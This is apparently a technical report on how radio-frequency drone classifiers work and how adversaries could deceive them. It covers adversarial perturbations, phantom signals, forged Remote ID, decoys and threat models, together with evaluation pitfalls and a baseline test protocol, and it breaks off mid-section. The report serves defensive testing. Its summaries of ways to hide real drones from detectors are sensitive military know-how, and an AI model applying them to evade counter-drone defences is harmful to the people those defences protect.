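# Deceiving machine-learning classifiers of drone radio signals: attacks, tests and defences

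## How a radio classifier recognises drones and how it can be deceived

Counter-drone systems detect small unmanned aircraft near places such as airports, power stations and military sites, and help staff decide how to respond. They use radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers. A radio receiver transmits nothing and can run all day. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames*, point out that it also avoids weaknesses of the other sensors: radar can miss aircraft under 250 grams, bad weather spoils camera images, and background noise drowns out the sound of propellers. However, a receiver can only detect a drone if the drone or its controller is transmitting.

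An RF classifier is a machine-learning model that labels received radio-frequency (RF) signals, here as drone or not, or by drone type. Engineers train it on labelled recordings until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing its rules by hand. It learns to rely on whatever features distinguished the recordings in each class. These may not be the features the engineers intended it to use, and most deception exploits that mismatch.

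### What a drone and its controller transmit

The pilot's controller sends commands to the aircraft, which sends back telemetry (position, battery level and other readings) and usually live video. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes these links as using the same licence-free bands as Wi-Fi, sometimes on separate channels and sometimes in one combined link. More advanced drones may use the mobile phone network instead. Drones also broadcast their identity and position through Remote ID, which regulators in the US and EU require.

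These transmissions look quite different. The control link sends bursts of 0.5 to 5 milliseconds that hop between frequencies. The video link occupies a wide band of frequencies, and its signal is built in the same way as a 4G phone's. The identity broadcasts that Li and colleagues studied last about 0.6 milliseconds and repeat every 0.6 to 3 seconds on average, so they are on air for at most about a thousandth of the time.

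The controller on the ground sends the commands, so a classifier that has learned to recognise the control link detects the controller rather than the aircraft. The aircraft may be a kilometre away or not flying at all.

### One signal from antenna to label

In *A Multi-Scenario UAV RF Dataset with Real-World Acquisition and Signal Processing Benchmarking*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded signals from 26 drones made by the Chinese manufacturer DJI and published the steps they used to classify them. The antenna turns the passing radio wave into a small voltage. A software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that leaves most of the processing to a computer, shifts the band of interest down to low frequencies and measures the signal 100 million times a second. Each measurement, called an I/Q sample, is a pair of numbers, I and Q, that together give the wave's amplitude and phase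 at that instant. One segment of the dataset holds about 140 million samples, or 1.4 seconds of radio.

That is too much for a classifier to take in at once. Zheng and colleagues cut the recordings into clips of one millisecond, 100,000 samples each, and turned every clip into a spectrogram, an image of the signal's power over time and frequency. The tool for this is the short-time Fourier transform, which slides a window along the clip and works out, for each position of the window, how much of the signal lies at each frequency:

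X(m, k) = Σₙ x[n + mH] · w[n] · e^(−j2πkn/N)

Here x is the list of I/Q samples, w is the window (which fades out towards its edges), N is the window's length in samples, and H is the number of samples it moves at each step. X(m, k) is the signal's content at frequency step k in time step m. Its squared magnitude, usually on a logarithmic scale, sets the brightness of one pixel. In their classification experiment, the researchers used a 448-sample window that moved by half its length, so a one-millisecond clip produced about 445 columns. They then shrank the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. A longer window would separate neighbouring frequencies better but blur the timing.

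From here on the task is ordinary image recognition. Hops appear as scattered dashes and video as a wide band. A convolutional network, a neural network that picks out local patterns in images, scores each label and chooses the one with the highest score. In this experiment the labels were 26 combinations of height, speed, manoeuvre and obstruction, and the network chose correctly for 96.04% of the test clips. This figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the clips for a given drone and condition generally came from one continuous recording. The network always chooses one of its labels, so a signal from an unfamiliar device gets a familiar device's name unless the designers add a way to answer "unknown" (open-set recognition).

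Other classifiers do not use spectrogram images. Kondratenko, Sova and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of unmanned aerial vehicles using RF fingerprinting and deep learning networks*, reduced each segment of signal to a short list of numbers and compared several methods of doing so. The best used a wavelet transform, which splits a signal into coarse and fine components, and reached 97% accuracy on four classes. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) proposes a network that needs no explicit frequency analysis and so fits on small embedded hardware. The choice of input matters to a tester because a disturbance that misleads one classifier may not affect another on the same antenna. A typical spectrogram, for example, keeps magnitudes but discards phase, so a classifier that relies on it lacks information that another may use.

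An adversary can normally only transmit a signal, which passes through the air, the receiver and the windowing before any network processes it. It cannot edit the spectrogram directly. For that reason, *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes perturbations learned at the level of I/Q samples. The paper presents its attack as the first physical adversarial attack on image-based drone detectors.

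The methods above use the shape of the signal and ignore its content. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a public guide, makes the same distinction for legal reasons, stating that detection tools analyse the technical characteristics of signals and not the content of communications. Remote ID is an exception, since regulators want people to read it. Li and colleagues used a neural network to find the Remote ID broadcast frames in the spectrogram, then demodulated and decoded them, and report 97.30% accuracy for the recovered identity data. A site with both a classifier and a decoder therefore gets a label for the waveform and the text of the message, and an adversary can falsify either without changing the other.

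### Is there a drone, which type, and which one?

People say that a system "recognises drones" when they may mean any of three tasks, and performance on one says little about the others.

A detector meant to report whether a drone is present can mistake a controller on its own for a linked drone. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*. They recorded three commercial drones in three states: nothing switched on, only the controller switched on, and the controller linked to a live aircraft. They then trained a simple detector, based on received power in different parts of the band, on only the first and last states, which is roughly how most of the earlier studies they surveyed set up the problem. The detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on linked and on background scans) of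 0.992 on those two states, but it reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans with only a controller switched on.

So the detector was closer to recognising whether drone equipment was switched on nearby, and it made this mistake without being attacked. Adding controller-only scans to the training data still left a false confirmation rate of 35%. A stricter rule, which also allowed the detector to give no decision, reduced this to 5%. But the detector then confirmed only 40% of the real links, down from 90%, and gave no decision on 42% of all scans. Most of the difficulty came from one older DJI model whose controller and phone occupy the same part of the band as the linked aircraft. For the other two models, the detector could distinguish controller-only scans from real links well. The measurements were made indoors at a distance of about two metres, with a deliberately simple detector, so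 the rates will not carry over to an airfield, but the omission that caused the errors, training without controller-only scans, might also occur in detectors used there.

Recognising the type means choosing among models or families of drone. Much of this research uses DroneRF, a public set of recordings from three drones. *A Two-Dimensional Deep Network for RF-based Drone Detection and Identification* (2023) explains that the first digit of each label gives presence, the next two give the type, and the last two give the flight mode, such as hovering or recording video. The survey *Securing the Skies* (2025) lists a convolutional network from 2020 that, on the same data, scored 99.8% for presence (two classes), 85.8% for type (four classes) and 59.2% for type and flight mode together (ten classes). Anyone who quotes the 99.8% should therefore add that it is for presence.

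Recognising an individual drone is a separate task from recognising its model. Two drones of the same model run the same software and send the same kind of signal, so a classifier has to tell them apart by their RF fingerprints, the small hardware-specific distortions that can identify an individual transmitter. A site might want this to confirm that the drone overhead is its own inspection drone and not another of the same model. Testing this ability requires a dataset with several units of one model. The dataset used by Zheng and colleagues has eight units of one model, seven of another and five of a third, but it has only one unit each of four of its eight models. For those four, a correct label cannot show whether the network recognised the individual or only the model. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a newer dataset recorded from a flying platform, covers 15 drones of 13 models and labels three units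 of one model separately.

Even with enough units, a transmitter's fingerprint is hard to isolate. Zheng and colleagues say that their recordings mix the transmitter's distortions with those of the receiver and the path between them, and that nobody can fully separate these in passive monitoring. A network could therefore learn to recognise the place or day of a recording while appearing to recognise the drone.

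### Four wrong answers

An adversary wants the system to end up in some particular mistake. Four are worth separating, because they call for different tests.

The simplest error is to label a recording of a drone's transmission as background. Testers count such cases in the missed detection rate, the share of signals present that the detector fails to report.

The system can also detect a drone but get its type or identity wrong. A smuggler could benefit if the system mistook their drone for the model that local surveyors fly. Harmless drones can also be mistaken for dangerous ones, which is the purpose of a decoy, a physical drone, usually unarmed, built to make defenders see a threat.

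A phantom drone appears on a receiver but does not exist. It distracts the defender, who may waste an interceptor on it, and after enough phantoms the staff may stop believing the alarm. The controller-only scans above were accidental phantoms.

The last is false dismissal, which means treating a real, dangerous drone as a decoy, a phantom or a spoofed signal (one transmitted so that others take it for genuine). This can happen even when every instrument works. The classifier reports a drone of the right type, and then a person or a later filter concludes that it is fake. The missed detection rate does not include this error, and an ordinary classifier has no label for it, so a tester who examines only the model's outputs will never find it. Defending against phantoms can make false dismissal more likely, because any rule that discards suspicious reports gives an adversary a reason to make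 a real drone look suspicious. The idea also appears in military vocabulary. *Electronic deception*, a glossary entry from ATIS, a US telecommunications standards body, lists "manipulative" deception, which covers removing telltale indicators or conveying misleading ones. The definition is broad enough to cover hiding as well, and the entry does not document a case against a drone detector.

Machine-learning research classifies these goals differently. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) adopts three from image recognition research: lowering the classifier's confidence, getting any wrong label (untargeted misclassification), and getting one chosen label (targeted misclassification). The last two are the same for a detector with only two labels, since the only wrong label for a drone is "no drone". For a classifier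 that identifies drone types, they differ, and passing for one chosen drone model is usually harder than passing for anything else.

The added difficulty depends on the model chosen. Their classifier identified a signal's modulation, the scheme by which a transmitter encodes bits in a wave. In the examples they examined closely, it tended to mistake a disturbed signal's modulation for a closely related one in the same family. By analogy, something similar may hold for drones that share a radio design, but their experiment involved no drones. They also assumed an attacker with a real message to send and left out signals made from nothing, so their scheme doesn't cover phantoms or false dismissal, which happens after the classifier has finished.

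### Jamming and deception

The IT Law Wiki quotes a US military definition of jamming as deliberate radiation meant to prevent or reduce an enemy's effective use of the electromagnetic spectrum. Jamming a drone detector hides the drone's signal in noise, so the information is no longer in the recording and a better model would not recover it. Deception instead supplies false information, so the recording remains usable but leads to the wrong conclusion.

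Crude jamming is easy to notice because it fills the band with noise, and the defender can then switch to cameras and radar. It also risks disrupting the adversary's own drone, which needs the same band. After a successful deception, the classifier's output looks ordinary and the defender has no particular reason to doubt it.

The literature uses these terms less consistently. Sharifi and colleagues, who write mainly about drones as the victims of jamming, distinguish jammers that flood a channel all the time, jammers that switch on only when they sense traffic, and "deceptive" jammers that imitate valid frames. This report counts the last group as deception, even though they are called jammers.

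An adversarial perturbation is a small signal, found by optimisation, that makes a model give a wrong output. It counts as deception, although it can look like weak noise and Flowers and colleagues use "jamming signal" and "perturbation" interchangeably. When they fed perturbed samples straight into their classifier, the perturbation needed 8 decibels less power than ordinary noise, or about a sixth as much, to drive accuracy below random guessing. The original signal was still much stronger than the perturbation, which worked by exploiting the changes to which this model was most sensitive rather than by burying the signal. A different model might therefore resist it.

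### Writing down the threat model

A claim that a classifier withstands attack is meaningful only if it specifies the attack. A threat model is the tester's written description of what the assumed attacker wants, where it acts, what it knows and what physical constraints it must meet. Flowers and colleagues proposed an early scheme for radio in 2019. Its main addition to the image-recognition version was the point where the attack starts.

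In what Flowers and colleagues call direct access attacks, the attacker alters the samples inside the receiver, just before they reach the classifier. This requires having already broken into the equipment, which is unrealistic at most sites. Such attacks are still useful in the laboratory because they expose the model's weakness without the effects of radio transmission. In "self-protect" attacks, the disturbance leaves the same transmitter as the signal it protects, so the two stay aligned in time, but both must travel over the air. In "cover" attacks, a separate transmitter sends the disturbance, perhaps on behalf of several small drones that cannot spare the power. The two signals meet only at the receiver, so the attacker cannot rely on them being aligned. Flowers and colleagues described cover attacks but did not test them.

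For drone detection, the 2019 scheme needs two more entries. One is the decoded message. As Li and colleagues note, the Remote ID rules require neither encryption nor authentication, so a forger needs only a message in the right format and no knowledge of any model. The other is the drone's physical appearance to sensors, meaning its size, shape, heat and manner of flight, which decoys exploit.

As for knowledge, testers speak of white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, with full, partial and no knowledge of the attacked model. Flowers and colleagues grade it a little more finely:

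- The attacker has every learned parameter of the model.
- The attacker has the architecture and the training data but not the parameters, and must find a disturbance that works on any model one could have trained from them.
- The attacker has only an oracle, something that reveals the labels for a limited number of trial inputs.

Papers use these terms differently, so their definitions need checking. In a footnote, the same paper describes an earlier attack as black-box although the attackers had the whole training dataset, which makes it grey-box under the definitions here. An attacker could plausibly have partial knowledge, because DroneRF is public and widely used, and anyone can train a stand-in model on it. An oracle is harder to obtain because a passive receiver does not transmit its results, but an attacker can infer them if the site reacts visibly whenever it detects something. Cautious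 testers start with the white-box case, because a defence that withstands it does not depend on secrecy.

An attacker who knows the classifier loses some of that advantage when the attack is transmitted. Flowers and colleagues simulated three effects that any transmitted attack meets: noise, a small error in the receiver's tuning, and a small error in where the receiver starts its clip. They call these attacks over the air, although they did not test them with real radio transmission. A tuning error of a tenth of a percent of the sampling rate made the classifier about 10% more accurate on the disturbed signals. Starting the clip four samples late made it as much as 20% more accurate at one attack strength. Such errors are practically certain in a real receiver. Noise also helped the classifier in three of the four modulations they tried, so a clean, close recording can be easier to falsify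 than a poor one. Filters and amplifiers distort the disturbance further.

These effects do not amount to protection, because the tested method was simple and did not account for them. The paper already mentions perturbations that stay effective when the timing shifts.

The attacker's main constraint is that the link must still work. Power used for the perturbation is not available for the message, and the perturbation also confuses the friendly receiver. With the simplest modulation tested, keeping the error rate unchanged at moderate noise took about 2 decibels more transmit power, an increase of more than half. With the densest, a strong perturbation corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise, which would have harmed the attacker more than the eavesdropper. An attack that hides the drone but cuts its control link achieves little unless the drone can fly on alone, so a tester should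 record the pilot's link quality as well as the classifier's accuracy.

This constraint does not apply to someone who sends a phantom drone signal, because they have no aircraft to control and no link to preserve. The imitation only has to be convincing.

A complete threat model can be short. For example, a remotely piloted drone adds a disturbance to its own transmissions so that the site's detector reports background. The adversary has the public training data but not the model, and does not know when the receiver starts each clip. The pilot must keep control of the drone throughout. Changing any of these conditions changes the test. The table below matches each kind of deception to the wrong answer it is meant to produce.

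| Deception | Where the adversary acts | Wrong answer sought | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation added to the drone's own signal | The drone's own transmitter | No drone, or the wrong drone | The pilot's link must still work |
| Perturbation sent from elsewhere | A separate transmitter | No drone, or the wrong drone | It must work at any timing |
| A flying drone imitates another type or individual | The drone's own transmitter | The wrong drone | It must match the features the classifier uses and still carry the link |
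| Imitated drone signal with no aircraft behind it | A separate transmitter | A phantom drone | The signal must be convincing at the receiver |
| Forged Remote ID | The decoded message | A phantom drone, or the wrong drone | Other sensors may contradict it |
| Decoy | Physical appearance to sensors | The wrong drone (a harmless one taken for a dangerous one) | It must really fly and look the part |
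| Real drone made to resemble a decoy, a phantom or a spoofed signal | Physical appearance, radio signal or decoded message | A real drone dismissed as fake | It must still be able to do its job |

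## Measuring accuracy before testing any attack

To test a deception, a tester measures the classifier's accuracy on ordinary signals, then measures it again with the deception added. The drop in accuracy shows the damage only if the classifier was recognising drones in the first place. Suppose it had instead learned to recognise the Wi-Fi traffic in the background of each training recording. A disturbance that drowns out the background will then cause a large drop, though it might barely affect a classifier that had learned the drone's own signal. A disturbance that garbles only the drone's signal will have little effect on accuracy, and the tester will wrongly report that the classifier is robust.

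### One recording in both the training and the test set

Researchers often record a drone continuously for seconds or minutes, cut the recording into short segments, and shuffle the segments into a training set and a test set. Segments from one recording share background traffic, receiver settings and a path through the air, so most test segments have near-duplicates in the training set. A classifier can then label them correctly by recognising the recording, a problem called recording leakage. Holding out whole recordings prevents this, because no recording contributes to both sets.

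*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, July 2026), a single-author preprint, first measured the effect on artificial data, where the right answer was known in advance. Each segment was a list of 20 numbers. The first number was weakly related to the drone's type, enough for the best possible classifier to be right about 65% of the time. The other 19 held no information about the type, but each recording had its own fixed offset in them, much as a real recording has its own background. Shulman used eight recordings per type and 50 segments per recording, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

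Without offsets, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, scored a balanced accuracy of 0.63 on shuffled segments and 0.62 on held-out recordings. With offsets four times as large as the random variation between segments, it scored 1.000 on shuffled segments and 0.497 on held-out recordings, a gap of about 0.5. Roughly 0.35 of that gap is inflation above 0.65, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on held-out recordings. The other 0.15 arose because the forest relied on the offsets and failed to learn from the one useful number.

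### How many recordings are enough

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 helps to explain when a classifier can memorise its recordings. Take n points in a space of q dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which can be done in 2ⁿ ways. The theorem counts the labellings for which a flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time:

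C(n, q) = 2 · [ binom(n−1, 0) + binom(n−1, 1) + … + binom(n−1, q−1) ]

Here binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position, meaning that any q or fewer of them are linearly independent.

As a small example, four points lie on a sheet of paper, and the boundary is a line through the origin with one label on each side. As the line turns through a full circle, it passes over each point twice, which makes eight crossings. Each crossing changes one label, so the line produces eight of the 16 possible labellings. The formula gives the same count, 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. With three points the line can produce six of eight labellings, and with two points all four. Separation is therefore certain when there are no more points than dimensions, and it succeeds for half the labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which is the standard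 capacity result.

In Shulman's data, large offsets group the segments of each recording into a tight cluster, which acts as one point in the 19 dimensions that contain offsets. With R recordings of each of two types, there are 2R points. If a flat boundary separates these points by type, a classifier can label every shuffled test segment correctly without using any information about the drones.

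Shulman gives the condition for this as 2R ≲ d, where d is the number of features, and says separability collapses beyond it. That threshold is too low. It marks roughly where separation stops being guaranteed, but the probability of separation falls to one half only at 2R = 2(d − 1), which here means 19 recordings per type. With 11 per type, just past Shulman's threshold, a flat boundary still exists with a probability of 0.9999. The second column of the table is calculated from Cover's formula, and the last two are Shulman's measurements with offsets twice the random variation.

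| Recordings per type | Probability that a flat boundary separates them | Forest accuracy, shuffled segments | Forest accuracy, held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.495 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.515 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.985 | 0.502 |
| 32 | below 0.001 | 0.972 | 0.543 |

With 32 recordings per type, almost no flat boundaries remained, but the forest still scored 0.972 because its boundaries need not be flat. Extra recordings hardly reduced the inflation, but they made the held-out score steadier, shrinking its 95% margin from 0.134 with two recordings per type to 0.030 with 32.

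The rule is harder to apply to a network that takes in spectrograms. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so applying the rule literally would require about 25,000 recordings per type. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the effective number of features is smaller, but it's hard to say by how much. A low count of recordings is a good reason to distrust a result, but readers still need the held-out score before trusting a result based on many recordings.

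### DroneRF with whole recordings held out

The public DroneRF data show the same pattern. *DroneRF dataset* (Allahham, Al-Sa'd and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory collection with 10.25 seconds of background and about 5.25 seconds of each drone in each flight mode. Two receivers captured the lower and upper halves of the band at the same time, and Shulman counts each pair as one recording. That leaves four recordings of the AR drone, four of the Bebop, one of the Phantom and one of the background. Only the AR and the Bebop have enough recordings to hold some out for testing.

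Shulman scored this test by macro-F1. For each type, precision is the share of segments labelled as that type that belong to it, and recall is the share of that type's segments that receive the label. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the types. With two equally common types, labelling by coin toss gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5. A classifier that always outputs "AR" gets an F1 of 0.67 for the AR and 0 for the Bebop, so its macro-F1 is 0.33, even though half its labels are right.

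The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.74 on shuffled segments, but it fell to 0.46, no better than chance, when Shulman held out one whole recording at a time. The exact size of the fall is uncertain, because a second comparison in the same paper gives 0.52 for recordings that appear to be grouped in the same way. The published interval for the 0.46 score, 0.439 to 0.470, is also too narrow, because Shulman resampled single predictions as if they were independent, when all of them come from eight recordings.

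Each DroneRF recording covers one flight mode, so when the recording of a hovering AR is held out, the classifier has to recognise an AR without having trained on one in that mode. Some of the fall may come from that harder task. The result doesn't settle whether anyone can tell these two drones apart by radio, but it does show that 0.74 was not evidence that anyone can.

DroneRF cannot confirm the near-perfect scores that many papers report on it for detecting whether a drone is present, though those scores may be right. The dataset has only one background recording, so parts of that recording always appear in both the training and test data. Shulman's detection rate at 1% false alarms fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.72, and varied widely between test rounds. *EchoHawk* (2026), on detecting drones by sound, avoids this problem by grouping drone clips by recording session and no-drone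 clips by source.

### Weak signals and unfamiliar places

Even with separate recordings, a test can be too easy if every signal is strong. Testers measure a signal's strength relative to the noise as the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). At −12 dB the noise has about 16 times the power of the signal, and at −20 dB it has 100 times.

In *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments*, Glüge, Nyfeler and colleagues (2024) tested neural networks on weak signals. They recorded drones and controllers in an echo-free chamber, then used software to mix the signals with noise, including recorded Wi-Fi and Bluetooth traffic. The networks kept a balanced accuracy of at least 85% down to a signal-to-noise ratio of −12 dB and fell to near chance at −20 dB. The researchers split the data by clip rather than by recording, so these figures may contain leakage too.

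Their earlier classifier had also done well in the laboratory but was hard to use. It classified 1.2-millisecond clips, while the controllers sent bursts of one or two milliseconds with long pauses between them, so the output switched between "drone" and "noise" while the same controller was transmitting. The team solved this by using 75-millisecond clips and tested the new version on the shore of Lake Zurich, with transmitters on a pole 110 to 670 metres away.

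Balanced accuracy outdoors was about 0.80, compared with 0.93 or more in the laboratory. Most errors were confusions between drones and noise. With every transmitter off, the simplest network correctly reported noise in 92% of clips when the antenna was turned sideways, but in only 55% when it faced the boardwalk and the open lake. Glüge and colleagues suggest that someone may have been flying a real drone on the far side. Nobody can check that now, so it is worth confirming by other means that no drones are present during a "no drone" period. Turning the antenna away from the transmitters weakened the signal by about 20 dB but reduced accuracy only modestly, so the test did not reach the limit of the method.

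Elyousseph and Altamimi (2024), in *Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based RF UAV Detectors*, varied the place as well as the strength. They recorded one drone controller indoors for training, then made separate test recordings indoors and at two outdoor sites, with the signal only just visible above the noise. A convolutional network received each power spectrum as a plotted image. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, received the same values as numbers. Out of 100 recordings at each place, this is how many each detector found:

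| Place | Convolutional network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, as in training | 99 | 100 |
| First outdoor site | 81 | 44 |
| Second outdoor site | 53 | 1 |

A buyer who saw only the first row would have chosen XGBoost. The network also did better when the researchers trained both on strong signals alone. It then found 87 of 100 medium signals and 37 of 100 weak ones, while XGBoost found two medium signals and no weak ones. Elyousseph and Altamimi conclude that image classifiers are more robust, but one controller and one example of each method are limited evidence for such a general claim.

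The test also includes no background recordings from the second outdoor site. A detector that labelled every unfamiliar signal "drone" would have scored 100% there, so the network may have earned part of its 53% that way, without recognising the drones. The robustness score is one minus the loss of accuracy (the printed formula has the sign reversed). A detector that misses everything everywhere has no accuracy to lose and counts as fully robust, so the accuracies themselves are more informative.

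Newer datasets can still have these gaps. Mgannem, Aloui and colleagues (August 2026) included real Wi-Fi and Bluetooth interference in *A labeled RF signal dataset for UAV detection and classification*, but they recorded the data indoors, in what they call a semi-controlled environment.

### Signals the classifier never learned

Drones change faster than the datasets used to train classifiers. *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video* (Mukhina, 2026) reported a warning in September 2026 from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Бескрестнов*, he is more cautious than the headline, saying that digital video is increasingly common on these aircraft and may one day replace analogue video entirely, which would make detectors built for analogue video ineffective. A new detector would no longer show the picture from the drone's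 camera, but it could still report the drone's presence and direction.

An ordinary classifier trained on the old signal may well label the new one "background". A common method of open-set recognition compares a signal's internal representation in the network with those of the training classes, and labels the signal "unknown" if it is too far from all of them. A stricter distance limit flags more new drones but also rejects more known ones. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a broader task: label the known drones, separate out the unknown ones, group them into likely new types, and learn those types without forgetting the old ones.

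Tests of whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar drones are often easier than field conditions. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) uses a public collection of 24 types of drone and controller and treats five classes as unknown. It excludes recordings made at medium and long range because some of those signals were very weak or absent. But a site will often first pick up a new drone's signal from far away, so the test omits the most important case, a signal that is both unfamiliar and weak.

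The first step in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) separates flying transmitters from ground transmitters. The drone signals are real recordings and the ground signals are generated by software, so a network could succeed by telling recorded signals from software-generated ones. Testing on held-out recordings would not reveal this, because the two classes would still differ in the same way. Fixing it would require real recordings of ground signals, preferably from the same receiver.

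Companies now sell detection of unknown drones as a product feature. DroneShield's *RfAI-3* presents the counter-drone manufacturer's new detection software as able to find drones that are in no catalogue. To show the need for it, DroneShield cites the 413 new unmanned systems that Ukraine's Defence Ministry approved in the first half of 2026, more than two a day. According to Military Aerospace's *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize*, the software looks for any emission across the spectrum, then compares it with known signatures. If nothing matches, it creates a new signature and shows it to the operator with a confidence assessment. The company planned to introduce the software from the second half of 2026.

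That is a sensible design, but DroneShield also claims it has "No exploitable gap" and supports this with no detection rate, false alarm rate or test conditions. Neither account cites an independent test. A buyer should ask for one in which the testers choose the unknown drones and keep them secret from the vendor. Military Aerospace points out that an unknown signal may come from unfamiliar equipment unrelated to drones, so the test should include some. Otherwise, a system that flags everything new would get a perfect score.

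DroneShield concedes that fibre-optic drones are a challenge. They trail a cable thinner than fishing line back to the pilot, which carries commands and video, so there is no radio control signal to receive. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* dates their first large-scale use to August 2024. Beskrestnov reported in November 2026 that Russian forces had also stepped up their use of cable-controlled Molniya drones, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

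Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A Russian unit facing those drones with a perfect radio detector would find at most 30% of them, if the cabled ones transmit nothing else. An officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade told 24 Канал, in *Не на оптоволокне*, that Russian forces still fly radio-controlled drones more often than fibre-optic ones, because cables limit range, speed and height. He added that fibre-optic drones are harder to count, because his side mostly discovers them after destroying them or by the cable they leave behind, so he may underestimate how common they are. Detecting fibre-optic drones requires other sensors, and a tester should list these drones as outside the classifier's coverage instead of leaving them out of the report.

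### A baseline protocol

The order of the steps below matters because a failure at an early step makes the later results hard to interpret. Shulman recommends most of the first step, and the rest follows from the weaknesses above.

1. Note which continuous recording each segment comes from, count simultaneous captures as one recording, and hold out whole recordings. Publish the score on shuffled segments beside the held-out score, since the gap between them estimates the leakage. State how many recordings each class has.
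2. Hold out at least one whole site, with background recordings from that site as well as drone recordings.
3. Hold out whole days at the sites used for training. Phones, routers and other transmitters come and go, and a classifier may have learned Tuesday's.
4. Hold out whole drone types, and add unfamiliar transmitters that are not drones and controllers with no aircraft linked to them. Report how often the classifier answers "unknown" to each group, and how often it wrongly does so for drones it knows.
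5. Repeat the tests at falling signal strength until the classifier fails, and report the missed detection rate at each strength. An average over all strengths hides the point of failure.
6. Run the system continuously at a site where other sensors or observers confirm that no drone is present, and count false alarms per hour.

Even a small error rate per clip produces many false alarms. An hour contains 48,000 clips of 75 milliseconds, so if 1% of them produce a false alarm, staff face 480 an hour. Requiring several positive clips in a row reduces false alarms from random errors, but helps much less when a nearby router causes the same error all day.

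Low false alarm rates also take a long time to demonstrate. If a system runs for T hours without a false alarm, and false alarms occur independently, the true rate could be as high as about 3/T per hour at 95% confidence. Showing that a detector raises less than one false alarm a day therefore takes at least 72 hours without one. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on DroneRF's 10.25 seconds of background, its true rate could be about a thousand an hour.

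The tester should then fix the alarm threshold and keep it for every attack test. Lowering it afterwards would make almost any attempt to hide a drone look less effective, but it would also cause more false alarms, which the attack test does not count.

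## Testing against interference designed to hide a drone

An adversary can try to hide a drone by adding a weak signal to what the receiver picks up, shaped so that the classifier reports background. The most direct evidence that this can work comes from *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, by Omer Gazit, Yael Itzhakev and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University (December 2025, revised January 2026). When they transmitted such a signal near a real drone, five detectors that had missed at most 9.6% of the drone's signals missed between 71.5% and 100% of them. The added signal was designed to have a tenth of the drone's power. In software tests, ordinary noise of that strength had made almost no difference.

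### Why equally strong noise does so little

A classifier changes its label when the input crosses a boundary between two labels. The simplest detector multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

Suppose a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of 256 inputs and reports a drone when the score is above zero. A disturbance shifts each input, and each shift changes the score by 0.01, up or down. An adversary who knows the weights can make every shift lower the score, for a total drop of 2.56. Noise shifts the inputs in random directions, so most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 0.16. To change the score as much as the adversary does, the noise needs 16 times the amplitude, which is 256 times the power, or 24 decibels more.

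The factor of 16 is the square root of 256. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for an input with d dimensions, random noise must generally be about √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This holds for flat boundaries and for gently curved ones. If an adversary can use only m randomly chosen directions out of the d, the factor is √(d/m), so with 1% of the directions a perturbation ten times the smallest possible size is enough. This case is closer to radio, where transmission rules out many disturbances, though not at random.

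Measured gaps can be much smaller than the theory suggests. Flowers and colleagues, for example, found a gap of 8 decibels, probably in part because their simple method did not find the weakest perturbation that would work.

Testing with random noise can almost completely miss a classifier's weakness to designed interference. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes in standard image collections. For a typical pair in one collection, small optimised changes could flip the label of 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images. Only 2.6% of them were ever mislabelled when the random changes were up to five times as large as the optimised one, and 41% when they were up to ten times as large. The effect grows with the number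 of input values, and a spectrogram of 224 by 224 pixels has far more of these than the small photographs used in the study.

A classifier that passes a noise test may still fail against optimised interference, but testers need the noise test as a control. If plain noise of the same power hides the drone just as well, the classifier is sensitive to interference in general, and the optimisation does not explain the failure.

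### One signal for every clip

The calculation above requires the exact input, but an adversary cannot know which samples a distant receiver will record. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, addressed this with a universal perturbation, a single signal that changes the classifier's output for most inputs. One signal can do this because different inputs are most vulnerable in similar directions. Their classifier sorted simulated clips into 11 kinds of modulation.

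Researchers state the strength of such an attack as a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR):

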